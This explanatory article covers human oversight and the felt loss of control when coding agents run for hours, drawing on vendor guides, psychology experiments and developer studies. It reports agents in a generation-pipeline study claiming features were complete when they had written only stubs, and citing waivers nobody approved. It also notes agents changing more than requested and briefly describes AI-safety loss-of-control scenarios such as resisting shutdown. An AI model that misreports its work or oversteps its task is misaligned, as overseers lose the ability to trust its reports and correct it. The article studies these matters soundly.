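# Human oversight and the feeling of lost control when coding agents run for hours

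## Coding agents that work for hours unattended

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges the task done. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and rework old programs by typing requests in ordinary language. In early 2026 most requests still took less than a minute, but an agent can also work on a single request for hours without human input. Some developers who wait for such a run say they have lost control of it, even when the resulting code is good.

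That complaint is puzzling, since those developers asked for good code. Understanding it requires knowing something about what happens between the request and the result, and when a person takes part.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop has to migrate to a different payment library, the ready-made code that its software calls whenever a customer pays. At 18:00 a developer asks a coding agent to carry out the migration and goes home. The agent works for six hours and changes 140 files. When it stops at midnight, the shop's software passes all its tests, which are small programs that check whether it behaves correctly. This is an unattended run because nobody watched the agent or answered any questions while it worked.

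### The loop

The language model inside a coding agent only takes in and produces text. Other software, called the harness, runs the commands that the model requests, enforces limits on them and stores the history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the developer's request with standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the folder in which the agent is working, and sends this prompt to the model. The model may reply with a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message for the developer and no tool call. The message may be an answer, a question or a report that the work is done, but the main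 product is usually the edited files. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls before that message arrives, and only then, in Bolin's words, "control returns to the user". Vendors call the whole period from one human input to the moment the agent stops a "turn", though "run" is a plainer word for it.

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of a developer who types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. The payment migration follows the same process over many more rounds. In each round, the agent finds code that calls the old library, rewrites the call and checks what broke.

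The tests also give the agent a reason to stop. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code glossary that without such a check, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself", and it treats having one as a precondition for unattended runs.

### Permission prompts and automatic approval

A tool call can delete a folder, so the harness can pause before an action and ask the developer for permission. Claude Code originally did this for every file write and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that this default prevents a developer from starting a large task and walking away. The payment migration would have stopped at its first edit, perhaps a few minutes after 18:00, and the developer would have found it still waiting the next morning.

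Claude Code now has several permission modes, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Manual mode asks for approval before most edits, commands and network access. Accept-edits mode lets the agent change files in its working folder but still asks before most other commands. In plan mode the agent can read and propose but not edit, and bypass mode removes nearly all the approval prompts. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions before they run, in place of the developer. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, touch infrastructure it does not recognise, or appear to result from hostile text the agent has read. Auto mode also nudges the agent to continue without stopping for clarifying questions. Other agents have similar levels. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent with manual, semi-automatic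 and automatic levels.

The default has since moved towards letting the agent work without interruption. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the company's individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, citing among other things how seldom users refuse a permission prompt. Later versions of Claude Code extended this to terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. One stated purpose was to make it practical to leave a model running for hours. A run in auto mode can still halt, because the harness goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Otherwise, a developer can start an ordinary session and leave it running unattended without configuring anything.

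### Compaction, diffs and pull requests

The harness sends the history back to the model at every step, so the prompt keeps growing. Over several hours, it can exceed the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. To let the model continue, the harness replaces the long history with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. According to Bolin, the developer had to type a command to trigger compaction in an early version of Codex, and the model wrote the summary as an ordinary message. Codex now compacts automatically once the history passes a set size. The replacement includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation, which the developer cannot read.

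Claude Code's summaries keep the developer's requests and key pieces of code, but detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. OpenDev works more gradually, shrinking older command output as space runs short. Whatever the method, the model that finishes the payment migration at midnight is probably working from a summary of what it did at 18:00. Claude Code also writes each message, tool call and result to a file on the developer's machine. This record of an agent's reasoning, commands and edits is called the trace of the run. The developer can read all of it the next morning, even though much of it has left the model's context window.

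Most developers, however, would look at the diff before the trace. The diff lists, file by file, every line the agent added or removed. On a team, it usually arrives in a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the shared code. Colleagues can comment on the proposal, and automated checks run on it. A diff across 140 files can easily be thousands of lines long.

People can review an agent's work in a pull request, but not every team requires them to. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. An engineer describes a task, and Codex opens a pull request. Other agents review it, and Codex revises the change until they have no more objections. Three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests this way in five months, and the product grew to about a million lines of code. Lopopolo cautions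 that this depends on a repository built around agents from the start, with custom automatic checks on its structure, and that other teams should not expect the same results without similar investment.

### A generation pipeline, stage by stage

In all these cases one agent receives a request and decides how to carry it out. A generation pipeline instead turns a request into software through a fixed series of agent stages. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) built such a pipeline with Claude Code and used it to recreate ten Linux command-line utilities, such as *grep*, which searches text, and *make*, which builds software from its source files. The agents worked from the published manuals and had no access to the original programs. Within each stage a main agent passed small tasks to subagents, each of which started with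 an empty history so that a mistake in one task would not carry over into the next.

1. Specification and tests. An agent reads the manual and extracts a checklist with one entry for each documented behaviour. It then turns every entry into test cases and adds any tests that are publicly available.
2. Design. An agent writes an architecture document and an implementation plan. The plan lists each place where the manual is silent or ambiguous and suggests a resolution, and a human operator decides. A separate critic agent reviews both documents until it has no further objections.
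3. Code. An agent implements the checklist one entry at a time: it writes code, runs the tests, repairs what fails and runs them again. The stage ends when all tests pass and the agent has either implemented every entry or marked it as not applicable.
4. Conformance audit. A new agent, which has not seen the coding session, compares the program with the manual, the checklist and the plan. It accepts the program, sends it back to stage 3, or refers a real ambiguity to the human operator.
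5. Security audit. Another new agent looks for memory errors and other exploitable defects. Its findings go back to stage 3 and the repaired program passes through stage 4 again, for up to 20 audits.

In principle, the pipeline needs a person only to settle ambiguities that arise during design or are escalated from an audit. In practice, when the manual and the tests did not resolve a question, the operator also ran the original utility to see how it behaved. The researchers also tested programs by hand.

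Stage 3 agents sometimes reported a feature as complete when they had written only a stub, or cited a waiver that nobody had approved. In *less*, a program for paging through text, the agents wrote eleven command-line options that the program accepted but ignored. Those options went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. *Make* had more serious gaps. It passed every test the agents had written and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps only when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and closing them took about another week.

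Under fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random input, the finished utilities were typically as reliable as the human-written versions and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but hung more often. The pipeline worked, but passing tests were weak evidence along the way, because agents had derived the tests from the same manual as the code. Passing tests may be stronger evidence in the payment migration, if people wrote the shop's tests before the run began. The developer cannot tell from a pass alone whether people did that, or whether the tests exercise the code that changed.

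### How long runs last

The broadest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which timed Claude Code runs from when the agent started to when it stopped, whether because it had finished, asked a question or been interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic guesses that the decline came partly from a doubling of the user base and partly from users returning from holiday projects to narrower office tasks. Run lengths did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product were changing along with the models.

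Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead of minutes. In about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, each human prompt set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Both sets of figures cover only interactive sessions, leaving out runs that developers launch from scripts, which are a substantial share of use. They also predate the August switch to automatic approval. The longest runs today are presumably longer than 45 minutes, but these data don't show by how much.

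Individual reports describe runs of many hours. Lopopolo writes that the OpenAI team regularly sees single Codex runs of more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep. In a December 2025 forum post, OpenAI described a run of about 12 hours in which Codex rewrote a build tool in another programming language, with a "watchdog" agent to keep the work in line with the requirements. Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, describes an uninterrupted run of about 25 hours in which Codex started from an empty folder and produced a design tool of about 30,000 lines. Codex could reread files containing the specification, the plan and the current status as it worked. Choi calls the run an experiment and says the result is not production-ready.

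The closest real counterpart to the payment migration is a rewrite at the company Checkly. According to *The Overnight Agent* (Vaughan, 2026), one Claude Code agent rewrote a service that handles 92 million messages a day, producing 13,000 lines of code by morning. Checkly released the new code to free accounts first, then to paying customers and finally to large enterprises, without a production incident.

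Vendors now advertise even longer runs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's latest model, describes engineering work that lasts for days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds of subagents or even more than a thousand. This claim rests on Anthropic's own testing. The other reports also come from companies that sell agents or from people who write about successful uses, and a run that wasted twelve hours is less likely to be written up. Six hours is well within what agents can do, but it is much less clear how often developers leave one running that long and how often it ends well.

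How long an agent runs is also different from how long its task would take a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR uses that human working time to measure how hard a task is. Anthropic cited the estimate alongside its own 99.9th percentile run time, then about 42 minutes, but warned against comparing the two directly because METR tested the model without human interaction or real consequences, while in practice agents pause to ask questions and users interrupt them.

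Agents can work much faster than people. Vaughan says Checkly's overnight run did a week's worth of engineering, and Lopopolo estimates that the OpenAI product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. If the payment migration went at a similar pace, the developer who left at 18:00 would come back to several days' worth of changes, and of decisions that somebody would otherwise have made one at a time.

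## Having control and feeling in control

Suppose the developer who started the payment migration at 18:00 checks on it from a phone at 20:00. At that moment, they have actual control of the run to the extent that they can see what the agent is doing, redirect it with a new instruction, stop it, and undo what it has already done. Felt control is their judgement of how much actual control they have, and it can be wrong.

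Each ability comes in degrees. A developer may be able to open the full trace on a phone but not find the one bad decision in it. A stop command ends the run but leaves half the shop's code on the old payment library and half on the new one. Restoring the files from a saved copy is usually easy, but it doesn't reverse a charge to a real card or recall a sent email. A sleeping developer can redirect the agent only if something wakes them before it finishes. Actual control does not depend on using these abilities, so someone who watches a run for an hour and rightly changes nothing has been in control throughout.

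Engineers who study accidents think of control in a similar way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of these engineers' methods to AI. The method models a system as a loop in which a controller acts on a process and learns through sensors what the process is doing. In the migration, the trace and the diff are the sensors, and the controller acts through new instructions and the stop command. The loop can fail because the sensors or the means of acting fail, or because information or commands arrive too late.

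### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The developer's role has an older name, supervisory control, the engineer Thomas Sheridan's term for overseeing partly automatic machines. The person sets a goal, a computer pursues it using its own measurements and corrections, and the person monitors and intervenes when necessary. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten levels of automation while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. Above that, it acts unless the person vetoes in time, and higher still, it acts first and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it decides everything and ignores the person.

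Claude Code's manual mode is near the middle of that scale, and its auto mode is close to the level at which the computer acts and then reports. A whole run has no single level, because some decisions are more automated than others. In the migration, a person chose the new payment library, the agent decides how to rewrite each call to it, and a person may still decide whether to merge the result. A developer may care a great deal about some of these decisions and not at all about others.

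### When the feeling is wrong

Actual and felt control can combine in four ways.

| | The developer feels in control | The developer feels out of control |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has control | During a ten-minute bug fix, the developer reads each edit and corrects the agent twice. Both corrections take effect. | The developer of the payment migration has a readable live view, a working stop command and a copy of every file from 18:00, but feels that the project has slipped away. |
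| The developer lacks control | The developer has listed commands that the agent must never run, but the harness does not enforce the list. | The connection to the agent's machine fails while the agent is changing a live database. The developer knows that they can neither see nor stop it. |

A developer who wrongly feels in control of a coding agent has no reason to check on it, so the mistake can last until something breaks. A developer who wrongly feels out of control may interrupt a good run or worry about it all evening. Making developers feel more in control without giving them more control would help the second developer but make things worse for the first.

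### Agency, trust, ownership and responsibility

A developer who says "I've lost control" may also mean that they no longer feel they did the work, that they don't trust the agent, that the code doesn't seem like theirs, or that they dread having to answer for it.

Sense of agency is the experience of causing an event through one's own action. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a paper on intentional action, illustrates it with a member of a firing squad in which one rifle conventionally holds a blank. He may doubt whether his bullet reached the prisoner, but he is likely to know whether he pulled the trigger. Likewise, a developer knows they sent a request at 18:00 but may have no sense of having caused a particular edit at 22:00. They can still feel strongly in control, because they know they could stop the run at any moment. Conversely, someone who types a command and watches it delete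 the wrong folder has a strong sense of agency but feels very little control.

Trust is the expectation that the agent will do the job well. A developer who approves every command because they expect mistakes feels a lot of control but has little trust. Another who leaves the agent running overnight may trust it while feeling little control, like an airline passenger who trusts the pilot.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, list perceived control among its sources, along with knowing a thing intimately and investing oneself in it. In their experiment, 240 people named a personal goal, such as walking more, and a language model generated a small app for each of them in a browser session of under half an hour. Another 60 people received a standard app. Giving the model information about a participant's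 interests increased their sense of ownership. Letting participants control the app's design by revising it through further prompts had no detectable effect, and those who revised more reported less ownership, perhaps because they were trying to repair apps they disliked. Ahmed and colleagues note that Draxler and colleagues found the opposite with generated text, where more influence over the text raised ownership and personalisation alone did not.

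Responsibility concerns who must answer for the result. The developer who merges the migration at nine the next morning may have to answer for every failed payment, even though they slept through the run and never felt in control of it, while a colleague with access to the stop command may feel quite in control and not have to answer for anything. Whether people feel responsible is a separate question, and giving orders seems to affect the sense of agency behind that feeling. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people experience action alongside machines, describes an experiment in which people who followed coercive instructions had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely. Those who gave the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. A developer who prompts an agent is in some ways like the person giving orders, although the experiment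 involved orders between people.

Researchers sometimes measure programmers' perceived control, agency and code ownership separately. *GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025) asked 25 developers about all three after an AI assistant had improved short pieces of code for them. Asking developers only whether they "feel in control" can't distinguish someone who wants a stop button from someone who misses writing the code.

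### "Loss of control" in AI safety

People who work on AI safety use "loss of control" in yet another sense. Barrett and colleagues quote the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". These definitions cover cases such as an AI system that copies itself to other computers or resists being switched off. They apply even if the system's operators feel secure, and they don't cover a developer who feels helpless beside an agent that would obey a stop command at once.

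The two uses are closest in what the safety report calls passive loss of control, where the AI system does nothing to undermine its overseers but people stop exercising meaningful oversight. One overnight migration is far from that. A company that merged every overnight run unread for years would be much closer, and its developers might feel fine about it. Barrett and colleagues also describe a view on which losing control of an AI system is a psychological harm in itself, whatever happens next. On that view, the developer's complaint matters even when the code is good, but it is still about the developer's experience and is not evidence that the agent has escaped control.

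### How psychologists study the sense of agency

Much of the research on agency concerns very short actions. One explanation for the sense of agency is that the brain predicts what a movement will cause and compares the prediction with what the senses detect. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* states that a match between the predicted and the actual outcome produces a sense of agency. When someone moves a mouse to the left and the pointer moves left, the movement feels like their own doing. If the pointer drifts upwards, they suspect that the mouse is broken or that somebody else is moving the pointer.

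Researchers can ask people how much they felt they caused an event, but the answers may reflect what people think they ought to feel. Many researchers have therefore also used an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, a tone follows after a short delay, and the participant estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger. Researchers usually interpret a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

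Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures to study automation. Their 13 participants came from a French aerospace laboratory but were not pilots and had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each supervised a simulated aeroplane. When another aircraft appeared on its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, enter it into the autopilot and press a button to engage it. The computer always detected the conflict. Beyond that, the researchers varied how much it did:

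1. The participant chose the heading, entered it and pressed the button.
2. The computer suggested the heading, and the participant entered it and pressed the button.
3. The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The computer did everything, and the participant watched.

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. It came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press. In the fully automatic condition, the delay was instead measured from a light and a sound that marked the computer's action. Participants estimated the delay on every trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

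With each step up in automation, the ratings fell and the estimated delays grew. Berberian and colleagues interpret the longer estimates as a gradual loss of the sense of agency, though automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay. In the first three conditions, participants performed the same final action, pressing the engagement button, but the amount of deciding and preparing they had done beforehand varied. The sense of agency therefore can't depend only on comparing a predicted result with the observed one, and choosing and planning seem to contribute too. The third condition resembles approving a command that a coding agent has already written, where the developer has to press a key but may have little sense of having carried out the action.

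People who only watched the computer had caused nothing, so their low ratings were correct, which makes the result less surprising. The experiment did not test whether a stronger sense of agency made anyone better at the task, a question Berberian and colleagues left for future research. The trials also lasted only seconds and each had a clear result, whereas an agent's run lasts for hours and involves many decisions whose results the developer may never notice.

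### The dispute over intentional binding

Some psychologists now doubt that the estimated delays measure agency at all. People may perceive causes and effects as closer together in time, whoever or whatever the cause is. If so, a person who only watches one event cause another should also perceive the delay as shorter. The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* already describes the aeroplane result partly as a weaker perception of the causal link between an action and its effect.

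*The sense of agency in near and far space* reports a direct test in virtual reality. Participants pressed a key that switched on a light bulb, had their finger pushed onto the key by an experimenter, or watched one event follow another. The researchers made the first event about equally predictable in all three cases. They found no evidence that voluntary presses shortened the estimated delay between the two events more than forced ones. Both shortened it compared with watching, so the effect was real, but intention didn't seem to produce it. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues more generally that people's inferences about causes explain the effect, and that the influence of intention was rather small in the studies that found one.

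Other evidence supports the original interpretation. In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) tried to reproduce a virtual-reality experiment by Suzuki and colleagues in which watching a virtual hand press a button had shortened the estimates as much as pressing it oneself. They suspected that uncertainty had hidden a difference, because when people are unsure how long a delay lasted, their estimates drift towards the middle of the range they have recently experienced, which can mask smaller effects. So in their first experiment they presented delays of the same length together. Their 26 participants estimated the delay at 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button themselves, and at 335 milliseconds when they watched the virtual hand. Two further experiments, including a direct replication, also failed to reproduce the earlier result.

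The dispute is unresolved, and it weakens the evidence from the delay estimates in the aeroplane experiment. Berberian and colleagues found that the two measures were closely correlated, with an average of −0.84 within each participant. But each correlation rested on only four points, one for each level of automation. It shows that both measures changed as automation increased, which would also happen if the delay estimates reflected perceived causation. The dispute doesn't affect the direct ratings, which come from 13 people who each gave one rating per level. These ratings are the better evidence that people feel less like the cause of an action as a machine takes over the decisions.

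### The stop button that nobody pressed

The ability to stop something can matter to people who never use it. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer, who summarised about two dozen of their experiments in the EPA's *Proceedings of the International Congress on Noise as a Public Health Problem* (1973). Participants worked on simple tasks while hearing bursts of recorded noise as loud as 108 decibels. The recording combined two people speaking Spanish, one speaking Armenian, a copying machine, a desk calculator and a typewriter.

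Participants got used to the noise within a 24-minute session. It hardly affected their work after the first few bursts, and physical signs of stress such as skin conductance declined. But afterwards, in a quiet room, people who had heard the noise missed more errors when proofreading and gave up sooner on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. Loudness mattered less than Glass and Singer expected. Soft noise at unpredictable moments left people less persistent than loud noise on a regular schedule.

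In some of the experiments, one group had a switch that would end the noise. They didn't use it, so they heard the same noise as everyone else, but they showed hardly any aftereffects. Glass and Singer suggested that noise people can neither predict nor stop makes them feel helpless, and that the helplessness reduces their motivation on whatever they do next.

Glass and Singer called this "perceived control", but if the switch would have worked, the participants also had actual control and just didn't use it. The result shows that having an ability can help people cope even when they don't use it. It doesn't support giving a coding agent a stop button that does nothing.

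Collins, Baum and Singer, in *Aftereffects Associated with One or Two Stressors*, later found the same pattern of aftereffects with noise, a flashing light or both. Their participants did mental arithmetic for 21 minutes, and some could end each burst by typing a sequence of keys. Others believed that some sequence would work when none did. Afterwards, those with full control found about 60% of the errors in a text and persisted on a letter-sequence task for 165 seconds. Those without it found 49% of the errors and persisted for 85 seconds. A group that could stop the noise but not the light did about as well as people who could stop both. However, the study did not test the unused switch, because participants with control used their control repeatedly. They presumably heard less noise, while the others spent the session trying key sequences that never worked.

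Newer experiments concern the feeling more directly. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation*, participants received electric shocks and bursts of noise, and one group could cut them short by learning which key went with which shape on a screen. Perceived control predicted participants' emotional reactions even after accounting for the control they actually had. In *Sense of control buffers against stress*, large online samples tried to stop a spinning wheel. The researchers raised or lowered felt control by changing the wheel's speed, the size of its segments and how it slowed down. People whose sense of control had been raised reported less stress in a later stressful situation than people who had watched a neutral video. But according to the assessment that the journal eLife published with the paper, participants with more control also won more often, so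 the benefit may have come partly from winning. Similarly, if developers who feel in control of their coding agents report less stress, the reason may simply be that the agents did what they wanted.

A working stop command might therefore make a long run easier to bear, even for a developer who never uses it. This is still a guess, because the noise was unpleasant in itself, the sessions lasted less than half an hour, and participants had to sit through them, whereas a developer waiting for a migration can leave.

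### Meaningful human control

These experiments don't show when a person who isn't watching can still be in control. Philosophers took up that question because of autonomous weapons, which might select and attack a target without a human deciding at the moment of the attack. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that having a person close to the decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. They proposed two other conditions.

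The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one of the people who designed or used it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

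Tracking in the payment migration depends on what happens in cases the developer never mentioned. Suppose a payment times out and the shop's software tries again. One reason that matters here is that no customer should pay twice. If the new library needs an extra identifier to recognise a repeated payment, the agent tracks that reason by adding it. If the agent leaves it out because every test still passes, it is tracking the tests instead. Tracking can also weaken during the six hours. If the developer wrote at 18:00 that failed payments must never be repeated automatically, and compaction removed that detail at 21:00, the agent may stop responding to a reason it had followed until then.

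Tracing requires someone who understands the likely effects of the run well enough to answer for them, so having a developer's name on the request isn't enough. A developer who knows that agents can lose early instructions, and has checked that the tests cover repeated payments, meets this condition. A manager who started the same run without knowing either fact meets it much less well, although someone who could easily have found out may still count as having been in a position to know. In a team like Lopopolo's, where agents review one another's code, tracing may lead to the engineers who designed the automatic checks rather than to whoever typed the request.

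Both conditions are hard to verify. Tracking concerns what the agent would have done in other circumstances, and one finished migration shows only what it did in these. People also disagree about whose reasons count. The developer may want the work finished by morning, while the shop's customers would prefer that somebody checked the refunds first. Still, the conditions explain how a developer can be in control while asleep, without relying on a phone by the bed. They also explain why a stop command alone is not enough, since a developer could have a working one within reach all night while the agent wrote code that charged customers twice.

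## How developers oversee agents and what they report

A developer who sleeps through a run can oversee it only before it starts and after it ends. Many developers also oversee mostly before and after a run when they are awake and it takes a minute. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they keep an agent's work acceptable. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. The interviewers asked separately about what developers did before, during and after a run, so these categories partly reflect their questions.

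Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had at least seven years of programming experience. They used agents such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and nearly all did so daily or several times a week. On production software, they usually gave the agent small tasks that it finished within about a minute. A few, who were building prototypes or were unusually advanced users, described runs of 15 to 25 minutes.

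### Before the run

Developers set limits by choosing how much the agent may do without asking, listing things it must never delete, ruling out certain code libraries, and writing a file of standing instructions about the project. One participant called that file the most important asset and revised it constantly. Others kept the default settings.

Several participants felt they had little control over what the agent did. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to habit, since most participants steered with individual prompts and rarely used standing instructions. Some also had little say in the setup, including one who used an agent that another team had installed and couldn't choose the model. These participants' runs usually lasted a minute or less, so long runs can't be the only cause of the feeling.

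Joint planning means agreeing with the agent on what to build before it builds anything. Participants asked the agent for a draft plan, questioned it ("why do you think we need two classes?") and corrected it. Some wrote the few lines of code that mattered most and let the agent write the rest. They also split tasks into pieces that they could test separately. One participant had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part, forget it hours later and decide differently in another. In the payment migration, half the shop's code might treat a timed-out payment as failed while the other half treats it as still pending.

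Participants often couldn't tell in advance how much guidance a task needed, or when guiding the agent would take longer than doing the work themselves. One gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may write code for exactly that journey, while an experienced programmer would also let the user set the length of the stop. Another participant kept telling the agent to write in Python even when that seemed obvious.

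Developers also limit how much of a plan the agent carries out at once. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers work for 45 minutes each on tasks they chose, mostly with Cursor or Claude Code. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means accepting an agent's code without reading it. Eleven of the 13 wrote the plan themselves or revised one with the agent's help. Two had plans of more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The typical participant assigned about two steps per prompt.

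Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 developers, who most often used Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Everyone in both groups had at least three years of professional experience. Although the survey didn't ask about control, 50 of the 99 mentioned determining the requirements and design themselves, and nobody described agents as suitable for fully autonomous work. The researchers recruited respondents through AI projects on GitHub, so this was probably not a sceptical group. But the study ran from August to October 2025, and developers may trust newer agents with more.

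Some evidence suggests that developers got better results from earlier agents when they handed over work in pieces. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers work on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had already contributed to. The developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since superseded, in sessions of about an hour. Those who gave the agent one part of an issue at a time resolved 83% of their issues, while those who pasted in the whole issue resolved 38%. Participants chose their own approach, so the difference may also reflect the issues they picked or how well they knew the code.

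### During the run

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored an agent live. Most never looked for its reasoning, and the rest only skimmed it. The researchers suspect that small tasks made monitoring unnecessary because the results arrived so quickly. Participants relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. One noticed that an agent "starts doing random things" after 30 minutes or an hour of work. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, and another participant usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

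By contrast, participants in Kumar and colleagues' study followed the agent live after 84% of prompts. However, they were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, and only three had used Cursor before. They also sent a prompt roughly every four minutes, including reading and typing time, so they had little reason to look away. Neither study shows how closely developers would watch an agent that runs for an hour or more.

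Participants in *Sharp Tools* stopped the agent early in 11% of cases. They stopped 39% of responses with more than three actions, such as edits or commands, and 9% of shorter responses. If all three percentages cover the same 269 prompts, the 39% figure comes from only about 18 responses, of which participants stopped about seven. A longer response also gives a developer more time to notice a mistake.

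Some of the developers' remarks suggest that they had lost track of the agent. One of Kumar and colleagues' participants was uncomfortable when it made edits "and I can't track exactly what and where". A developer observed by Huang and colleagues disliked an agent "changing stuff without me actually understanding what's going on". Another of Kumar and colleagues' participants said that the agent "took over" and left a mess, but this participant failed to resolve the issue, and a feeling of lost control is much easier to explain when a run goes badly.

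*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on why developers step in. It reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Respondents came from 25 countries, with nearly two-thirds from the United States, and had used agents for a median of 12 months. Most used several agents, and 79% used Claude Code, 59% GitHub Copilot and about half Codex. Wu and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, referrals and Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They discarded about two-thirds of the submissions as incomplete, rushed, duplicated or otherwise unreliable. They did not report how long respondents' runs lasted.

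Of these developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had requested (51%). About a third intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command or modify files it should leave alone. These reasons partly match the points at which developers would like an agent to check in.

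Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code and found a similar pattern. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind.

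### Approving actions

An agent that asks permission gives the developer a chance to prevent a mistake, but developers often approve without looking closely. Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of action, including reading secret files, connecting to outside services and running destructive commands. They found that 64% of respondents often approved at least one kind without close review. Among developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. A developer who checks every line of the payment migration could therefore still have let the agent read the shop's customer records without reviewing the request closely, and the finished code might not show it.

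Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Among respondents who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard about more incidents and approved more actions. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also approved most kinds of action less carefully than other respondents did. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action.

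Quick approval can be reasonable, since most commands are harmless and developers see the same ones many times. Some developers may also have approved certain commands in advance, which the survey did not ask about. Still, an Anthropic test suggests that attention fades during a session. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose in the test environment than in their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support its move to automatic approval.

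In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission prompt often contains a single command whose purpose depends on its context. Developers may be better at judging whether an agent has understood them than at judging its individual actions, which would fit the reasons they give for stepping in.

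### After the run

Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants talked about reviewing results more than any other kind of oversight. They compared versions of files, ran tests, tried the software by hand and sometimes asked another model to judge the code. How much they checked depended on what the code was for. One participant read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because coworkers would rely on that participant to know exactly how it worked. Another let an agent "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would need to maintain.

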